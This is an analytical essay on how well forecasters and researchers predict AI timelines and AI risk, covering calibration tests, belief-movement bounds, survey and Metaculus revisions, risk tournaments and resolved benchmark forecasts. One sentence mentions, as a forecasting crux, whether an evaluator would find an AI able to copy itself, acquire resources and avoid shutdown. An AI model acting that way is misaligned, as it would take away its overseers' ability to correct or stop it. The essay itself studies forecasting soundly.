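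In February 2025, Carlini thought it was too early to grade the answers. He planned to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how they were doing. He doesn't appear to have published any scores since.

### Why calibrated ranges must overlap

Carlini's observation follows from a general rule. Suppose a hundred people each give an 80% range for the same date, and all of them are calibrated. Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true date, so on average 80 of the hundred will contain it. This is true even if people copied from each other, because averages add up whether or not the ranges are independent. The actual number depends on the date, and might be 90 if the date is 2040 and 30 if it is 2090. But an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one date must lie inside 80 or more of the ranges. If there is no such date, these people can't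 all be calibrated.

Disjoint ranges on a single question don't prove miscalibration, though, because good forecasters sometimes come across misleading evidence and end up far apart. This can't happen often. Two people who give calibrated 80% ranges each miss 20% of the time, and at least one of them misses whenever their ranges are disjoint, so their ranges can be disjoint on at most 40% of questions. For 90% ranges the limit is 20%. If a large group gives 80% ranges and at most half of them can be right on one question in ten, then an average of at least 83% must be right on the other nine for the group to be calibrated. Carlini's remark that the pattern held on every question is therefore stronger evidence than his example, although about fifteen questions on one subject are far from independent.

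People may also have understood the question differently. Two readers with different programming contests in mind could give disjoint ranges and both be right. Passing the test is weak evidence that the ranges are accurate. If everyone had said "2030 to 2032" for human-level AI, the ranges would match and could still all be wrong. The test only detects ranges that are too narrow to cover the group's own disagreement, and it doesn't show which members are wrong.

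### The bound applied to AI researchers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey suits this test because half of the respondents gave 10% and 90% years, which are the ends of an 80% range. Adamczewski published only the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of these answers, but they are enough to set an upper limit on the overlap between ranges.

The share of ranges that contain a given date is the share that have begun by then minus the share that have already ended. For full automation of labour (FAOL), at most 70% of the ranges can contain a date between 40 and 100 years after the survey. At most 85% have begun by then, because the 85th percentile of the 10% answers is 100 years, and at least 15% have already ended, because the 15th percentile of the 90% answers is 35 years. For any other date the limit is 50%, because at most half of the ranges have begun before 40 years and at least half have ended after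 100 years.

The exception is the hundredth year. Many people type 100, so a range of 10 to 100 years and a range of 100 to 500 years overlap only at that year, and the percentiles would allow up to 85% of ranges to include it. But people who typed 100 presumably didn't mean to distinguish it from 99 or 101.

Ties aside, then, at most about 70% of these 80% ranges will contain the date of FAOL, whenever it arrives. The true maximum is probably much lower. About 35% of the ranges begin between 40 and 100 years after the survey, and about 35% end between 35 and 100 years after it. The maximum could reach 70% only if every range in the first group began before any range in the second group ended.

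The percentiles for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are inconclusive. They allow up to 85% of the ranges to contain a date 5 to 15 years or 20 to 50 years after the survey, more than the 80% that calibration requires. The real overlap could be much smaller, but checking that would require the individual answers.

FAOL is also only one question, and an odd one, given how much its date seems to depend on wording. A better test would use the whole survey, in which Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, with around 250 people answering on each. Adamczewski has released the data and his code, so anyone could compute the exact maximum overlap for every milestone and see how often it falls below 80%.

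### How far a rational forecast should move

If a forecaster expects tomorrow's news to raise her probability on average, she should raise it today. Her present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this fact in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to work out how much a rational person's beliefs should move in total.

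One measure of uncertainty about a yes/no question is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and zero once the answer is known. Movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof for a single update from p to q uses the fact that q equals p on average. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty is p − p² − q + q². Since p and q cancel on average, the average fall is also the average of q² minus p².

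Augenblick and Rabin's example is a bet that two coin tosses will both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16.

| Tosses | Path of the probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four movements average 3/16. For any question that starts at 25%, the average movement must be 3/16 however someone learns the answer, whether all at once or in many small steps.

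If someone's forecasts regularly move more than this, her probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, which means they were too extreme to begin with. Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts that more than 3,000 people made on nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014, and found that on average they moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

Showing this takes a lot of data, however. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, but Augenblick and Rabin can rule out rationality with 95% confidence from a single sequence of forecasts only if the movement exceeds 2.69. That would take 68 swings of 20 percentage points, though they suspect the true threshold is about half as high. A single sequence that hardly moves can never fail the test, however stubborn the forecaster.

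### From probabilities to dates

AI forecasters mostly publish dates, which makes the test harder to use. For an average date, the expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know the spread, even huge revisions are compatible with perfect rationality. Medians, which people usually quote, don't follow this rule. For example, someone who always thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in the coming year will push her median back by one year every year, without making any mistake.

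Converting the date back into a probability avoids this problem. Suppose a forecaster's 80% range begins in 2036, so she gives arrival by 2036 a 10% chance. If her median later moves to 2036, that probability has risen to 50%. Since her later probabilities must average 10%, this can happen at most one time in five. If it happened more often, those cases alone would push the average above 10%. The same limit applies at the other end of the range. A median that moves to the old 25% date is no surprise, because that can happen up to half the time.

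What matters, then, is where the new median falls in the old distribution, and not how many years it moved.

### Metaculus

The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away some four years later. In the year to February 2026, the median date slipped by about two years, to 2033.

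The later move was small compared with the movement the forecast itself implies. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. Between the first two dates the probability rises by about 5 points a year, so moving the median by two years changes the probability for a given year by about 11 points. Squared, that change is 0.012, about 5% of the total squared movement expected from a question that starts at 50%. Copies of the page show the headline date moving again a few weeks later, from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 to September 2032 on 15 March, a change of about 3 points.

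The shift from about 2070 to about 2030, by contrast, would be unremarkable only if users in 2020 already thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. If they gave it a 10% chance, they should have seen at most a one in five chance that their forecast would move to about 2030. If they gave it 5%, that chance should have been at most one in ten.

The median forecast also reversed direction on a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which has an easier definition. It stood at 2033 in 2020, drifted later and then fell back to 2033 in a week, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Three releases seem to have triggered the fall: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, which suggested that companies had been training their models inefficiently. Returning to the same date adds movement without reducing uncertainty, which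 the test penalises.

Forecasts about future forecasts resolve quickly. In 2020 Metaculus asked users to predict the date that top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. The pooled answer was May 2035, with a 50% range of May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters said June 2030, just before that range. A 50% range should miss half the time, so one miss isn't strong evidence of overconfidence. But dozens of similar questions would show whether forecasters know how much they are likely to change their minds.

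### The surveys of AI researchers

The pooled 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested whether the larger shift could be due to chance in who replied. Using the answers of respondents who gave years, they found that chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0001).

Even so, the new date of 2047 was well inside the old pooled range. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies about a one-third chance by 2047. The new forecast raised that to one half, which is an ordinary-sized revision.

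The FAOL date has moved more, becoming 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023. The pooled distribution is wide enough to include these shifts too. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. But the typical individual range in 2023 ran only from 2063 to 2123, which excludes the pooled dates from 2016 and 2022 (2136 and 2164), so most respondents would have found movement on this scale startling. Part of the gap between the individual range and those pooled dates comes from the fixed-years format, which produces later answers.

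AI Impacts draws a fresh sample each time, though, so we don't know how much any individual researcher revised or whether anyone was startled. The 2023 survey also added four publication venues to the original two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

### Two forecasters who kept records

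That requires people who wrote their forecasts down. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published later by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, lists the medians both had held.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
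|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's revisions are the most useful because he also gave probabilities for a fixed year. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%. By July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, it was about 20%. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so the chance by 2036 was about 50%. The squares of those two changes add up to a movement of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. For a forecast that starts at 10%, the expected movement over the whole life of the question is 0.09, and the next decade's news could still move his.

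In 2021, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI was wide. It ran from around 2036 to some time after 2100, since he gave about a one in three chance that it wouldn't arrive this century. Yet within three years his median had moved to the early end of that range, which should happen to a rational forecaster at most about one time in five. The early end seems to have been set too late, and adding decades to the late end wouldn't have fixed that. Lifland says he was discounting short timelines at the time because he thought people who go into AI safety are inclined to believe in them.

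Kokotajlo's biggest jump, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, is harder to judge. In early 2020 he gave a 40% chance by 2040, but there is no record of the chance he gave for 2030. If it was 10%, a jump this large should have been rare, but if it was 25%, the jump was unsurprising.

Journalists have paid much more attention to his recent move in the other direction, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake. In December 2022 his median was 2027, about four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was the end of 2030, about five years away. Suppose someone thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year if it had not arrived already, and her median was four and a half years away. She would have given a 63% chance that the next three years would pass without AGI, and if they did, her median would have moved three years later.

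Some of the reported movement came only from comparing two different statistics. The Guardian and several other outlets compared 2027, the year Kokotajlo and his colleagues had once thought most likely, with a later median. In a distribution with a long right tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing them suggests a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

### Changed definitions, changed crowds and shared news

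Definitions also shift in the genuine records. Kokotajlo's series combines statements about human-machine parity, HLMI, a "point of no return", the automation of 99% of remote jobs, and AGI. The choice of milestone can easily change a forecast by several years. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median of October 2033, while the median for "weakly general" AI was May 2027.

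A crowd's median can also move because the crowd changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives at all, about 17 years later than the Metaculus median. The two medians use different definitions and come from different groups of people. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts those who are unusually interested in AI. If a site's membership shifted from one kind of person to the other, its median date could move by years even if no one changed their mind.

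Even when the same people change their minds, they may be reacting to the mood around them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how predicted AGI dates moved closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then further away than before in the second half of the year. By the time its host, Rob Wiblin, published his explanation, opinion had swung back. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* he points out that the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady pace since September 2024, throughout these swings. That looks like overreaction, but the evidence is a description of what people were saying, and the Metaculus forecast, which is at least numerical, moved by only about 11 points.

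The Metaculus slide, the 2023 survey and Lifland's revisions also shouldn't be counted as three separate failures, because all of these people were watching the same few AI companies and influencing one another. Kokotajlo, for example, lengthened his timelines in February 2025 largely because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. If a sensible person in 2020 would have given the progress in language models a 10% chance, then it surprised most sensible people at once, and a hundred of them moving their dates is not much stronger evidence of overconfidence than one person doing so.

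## What disagreement about catastrophe says about individual confidence

If one person gives AI-caused extinction a 3% chance and another gives it 0.4%, neither outcome would prove either of them wrong, because both estimates allow for either outcome. By contrast, when two forecast date ranges don't overlap, at least one must be wrong. Still, when people remain as far apart as 3% and 0.4% after months of argument, it's fair to ask whether they should be as confident as they are.

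### Four months of argument

The fullest record of this disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and their written reasons for them. The institute offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

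Paying forecasters for accuracy is hard when a question resolves in 2100. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came.

These are the median forecasts for AI, from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The last column is calculated by division.

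| AI causes | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The multiples shrink as the deadline recedes, so part of the disagreement is about how soon things could go wrong.

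Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of embarrassment because the answers wouldn't be known for so long. As support, they note that those most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts only on long-range questions, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

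The second finding shows that these people misjudged their colleagues, but not that they misjudged AI. The first need not reflect a mistake about AI either, because someone who thinks the danger will come from machines that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the century.

Participants had more mundane explanations for the stalemate. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, one recalled that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, long enough to forget the details. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to the task.

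Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the low estimates. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all of them, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other. Predicting the views of people you know is probably not the skill needed to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

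### Two months with fewer people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with only 22 people and far more contact. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants to put it above 10%. They found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

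The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
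|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the least worried member of the concerned group ended with a higher forecast than the most worried sceptic. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts, but three of those six said the reason was policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react.

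The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

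### What disagreement costs on average

Suppose there were many questions like this one. A forecaster who assigns each one probability p expects an average Brier score of p(1 − p). If the events really happen at rate t, her average will be t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p². The difference, (t − p)(1 − 2p), is how much worse she does than she expects.

Now assume that the group's mean forecast, m, is right, so that t = m. The shortfall then expands to (m − p) − 2p(m − p). The first term averages to zero across the group, because forecasts above and below the mean cancel. The second averages to twice the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). So if the mean is right, members of a group that disagrees will on average do worse than they expect by this amount.

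If one forecaster says 25% and another says 1%, the mean of their estimates is 13%, each estimate is 12 points from it, and the variance is 0.12², or 0.0144.

| Forecast | Score she expects | Score if 13% of events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1275 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.1275 |
| Average | 0.0987 | 0.1275 |

The excess is about 0.029, on an expected score of about 0.099. The forecaster who said 1% does far worse than she expected. The one who said 25% does better than she expected because she was underconfident, with an estimate closer to even odds than the facts warranted.

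The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration were in two groups, whose final mean estimates were 23.8% and 0.46%. These means imply an excess of at least 0.027, since differences within each group can only add to the variance. A more ordinary group would show a smaller excess, because the institute chose these people for their widely differing views. The tournament's median extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38% imply an excess of only 0.0003, since the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities.

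The same result holds for forecasts of quantities, with squared error in place of the Brier score, so it can be applied to LEAP, the institute's expert panel, whose first three waves focused on AI progress, science and adoption. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If these are shares of variance and the pooled distributions are right, then with total variance set to 100, the average squared error will be 49 + 2 × 51 = 151, about three times the 49 that the experts expect.

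This all assumes that the mean is right, which isn't guaranteed. For the forecasters at 25% and 1%, the excess shrinks as the true rate falls and disappears at about 9%. Below that, the pair do better on average than they expect. If the true rate were 1%, the lower forecaster would be exactly right and the higher one badly underconfident.

### When everyone can be calibrated

There is a more basic exception. People who know different things can disagree without anyone making a mistake.

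In a variant of the earlier bet that two coin tosses will both come up heads, Ann sees only the first coin and Ben only the second. Whoever sees heads says 50%, and whoever sees tails says 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated. When Ann sees heads and Ben sees tails, they disagree by 50 points and their mean is 25%, but the bet has lost. When both see heads, their mean is 50%, but the bet has won. In both cases the mean is underconfident because averaging doesn't combine what they know.

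When calibrated forecasters hold different information, their average is usually too close to the probability they would have given without that information. For a rare event, a better estimate can therefore be closer to 50% than their average is. Suppose two people start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they multiply the odds by about 27, and someone who knew both would say 22%.

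Forecasts of 25% and 1% are harder to combine, because the answer depends on where the two people started.

| Shared starting point | Probability given both people's evidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 25% | 1% |

In the top row, the 1% forecaster has learned nothing and should adopt her colleague's number. The bottom row reverses their roles. An onlooker who doesn't know who learned what can't tell which row applies.

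### What the two sides knew

If people disagree about AI risk because they have different information, the obvious explanation is that the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) raised this suspicion about the tournament, where AI was one subject among many. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, provides some evidence for it. Many of the experts had encountered few of the core ideas in AI safety, and those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. This doesn't show that learning the ideas would have worried them, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

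The adversarial collaboration is a better test because it supplied the missing arguments. The organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and found that each side could summarise the other's position well. The sceptics' median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of the disagreement.

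According to the tournament's report, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the concerned had known something about AI that is hard to put into an argument, such as how fast the research was going, their forecasts for the next few years should have differed from the others'.

Most of the disagreement about risk is probably about what happens once advanced AI exists. The tournament's experts expected it sooner than the superforecasters, with a median date of 2046 against 2060 according to Hadshar, but this explains only a little of the gap between their risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the institute told people to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went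 from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly higher than the 88% given by the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned differed in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40% and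 the sceptics at 30%.

In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. A general tendency to find disaster plausible would produce that pattern, but private knowledge about AI wouldn't. The mix of participants might also produce it, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about all of these risks.

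Private information could matter more in future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. An outsider might therefore one day have good reason to treat a lab researcher's forecast like Ann's view of the first coin. But the disagreements of 2022 and 2023 seem to have been mostly between people who had the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

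That puts AI risk closer to the case where disagreement is a sign of error, but the mean could still be wrong. Averaging would remove much of the error if forecasters' mistakes were independent, but people who share an outlook share its mistakes. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, so eleven concerned forecasters probably provide much less information than eleven independent opinions would.

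### Should equals meet in the middle?

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should lose a lot of confidence in $43 and take $45 about as seriously. She can't dismiss $45 because the right answer is $43, since that is what they disagree about. She needs an independent reason, such as noticing that her friend is drunk.

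In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. If someone favoured her own answer every time she and a peer disagreed about a bill, each disagreement would count as a little more evidence that she was the better judge, and she could become sure of it without ever checking a bill.

Thomas Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that equal weight neglects the evidence the two people began with. If the bill really is $43 each, the friend who added it up correctly has responded well to the figures and the other hasn't, so the two aren't equally justified now, even though they started as equals. Kelly accepts that the disagreement is a reason to be less sure, but denies that it cancels out the original evidence. The person who judged that evidence well may therefore not need to move as far as the one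 who judged it badly.

Kelly may be right about what people ought to believe, but his view is hard to act on. Both the concerned and the sceptics think the evidence favours them, so whichever group has misread it will feel as entitled to keep its opinion as the group that has read it correctly.

Whether the two sides are peers is also open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This is the kind of independent evidence Christensen asks for, though it covers three years and the dispute is about a century. Elga notes that opponents in arguments over abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each thinks the other has been wrong repeatedly and has little reason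 to see them as a peer. The same is true of the sceptics and the concerned, who also disagree about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought that people concerned about AI risk should revise their estimates more than the skeptics should. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade a group of proven forecasters to put the risk at even 1% or 2% is probably wrong too. The reader added that the concerned group has more at stake personally, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the superforecasters' record, and Rosenberg and colleagues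 note that most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead.

### Which way to move

Averaging the final medians of 20% and 0.12% would give about 10%, which is half the concerned group's number and more than 80 times the sceptics'. A sceptic who thinks the evidence is weak will find this absurd, and a concerned forecaster may find it complacent.

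If a forecaster gives a probability p and the true rate is t, her average Brier score will be worse than she expects by (t − p)(1 − 2p). A forecaster below 50% therefore does worse than she expects if the true rate is higher than her forecast, and one above 50% does worse if it is lower. A forecaster at 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median for extinction, and one at 95% are both overconfident if the true rate is anywhere in between. At a true rate of 20%, the first expects a Brier score of 0.004 and gets 0.198, while the second expects 0.048 and gets 0.723.

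In the adversarial collaboration, the median forecast was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned forecasters. Because both medians are below 50%, each is overconfident if the true rate is higher and underconfident if it is lower. Both are therefore overconfident only if the true rate is above 20%. If it is between 0.12% and 20%, the typical sceptic is overconfident and the typical concerned forecaster is underconfident. If it is below 0.12%, both are underconfident and should lower their estimates.

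## Forecasts about AI that have already resolved

Forecasters have answered more than two hundred questions about AI that have since resolved. Most were about outcomes such as test scores only a year or two ahead, so the results can't settle when human-level AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. But they do show how far off people's numerical forecasts about AI are, and in which direction. For each miss, it matters whether the best guess was too far off or the range around it was too narrow.

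### The milestones from 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at the video game Angry Birds and writing good Python code. Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) checked which of the tasks AI systems could do. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. To allow for that year, Levermore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

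Going by the median answers, researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen in that time. Levermore judged that ten had, though he was only 90% sure that the right count lay between 7 and 15. Sorting his table by the researchers' probabilities gives this:

| Median chance of the milestone within 5.5 years | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
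| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore reports that it would have been worse if researchers had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). Applying his scoring rule to his published table gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead, but the original dates still score best, so the centre of these forecasts was roughly right.

Researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers weren't guessing, since Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random. But he thinks AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of mastering Angry Birds within six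 years and only a 50% chance of writing good Python code within ten, but of the two, AI systems learned only to write the Python.

This record provides little evidence about whether the ranges were wide enough. Researchers had given only one milestone at least a 90% chance of being reached by the cut-off, so it was too early to see how many would be reached after their ranges ended. The medians also don't show how wide each person's own range was.

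### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

The best-known failure came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. He asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters gave probability distributions rather than single scores, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

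In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year of forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

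The other two results were less extreme. AI systems did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool them. Both results fell towards the edge of the forecasts, but forecasters had given them some real probability.

The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have contained the result without the limit, but he didn't think his range for MATH would have. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. Its members put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, but a model reached that score in 2022.

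The MATH forecast had both faults, but the timing of the result suggests that its narrow range was the worse one in the first year. The 50.3% score came out on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Forecasters couldn't have known the date of a single paper, so they should have given substantial probability both to a score near 7% and to one several times higher. A reader pointed out a precedent for such a jump in Lambada, another language benchmark, where scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

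The central forecast was also wrong over a longer period. In 2021, the contest's forecast for MATH in June 2025 was a score of a little over 50%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. AI reached that score about three years early.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he compared them with other people's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median in mid-2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. But on MATH, Hypermind's range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, so he scored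 Hypermind's forecast as better than his own.

### Metaculus's record

Metaculus has a much larger sample than two or four benchmarks. In 2023 it reviewed its 152 resolved questions about AI. On the 64 yes/no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. When Metaculus simulated the same questions with a perfectly calibrated crowd, the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd's score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out a fair amount of miscalibration.

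For the 88 questions about quantities, Metaculus used a score that averages the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the answer be at most x?". The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. A member of Metaculus's staff said that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. Such overconfidence affects the log score much more than an averaged Brier score.

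The direction of the errors depends on the subject. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. For each, he noted how much probability the Metaculus forecast had given to slower progress than occurred. Over all 69 questions, these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as a calibrated forecaster's would be. But this was because two opposite biases cancelled out: progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly.

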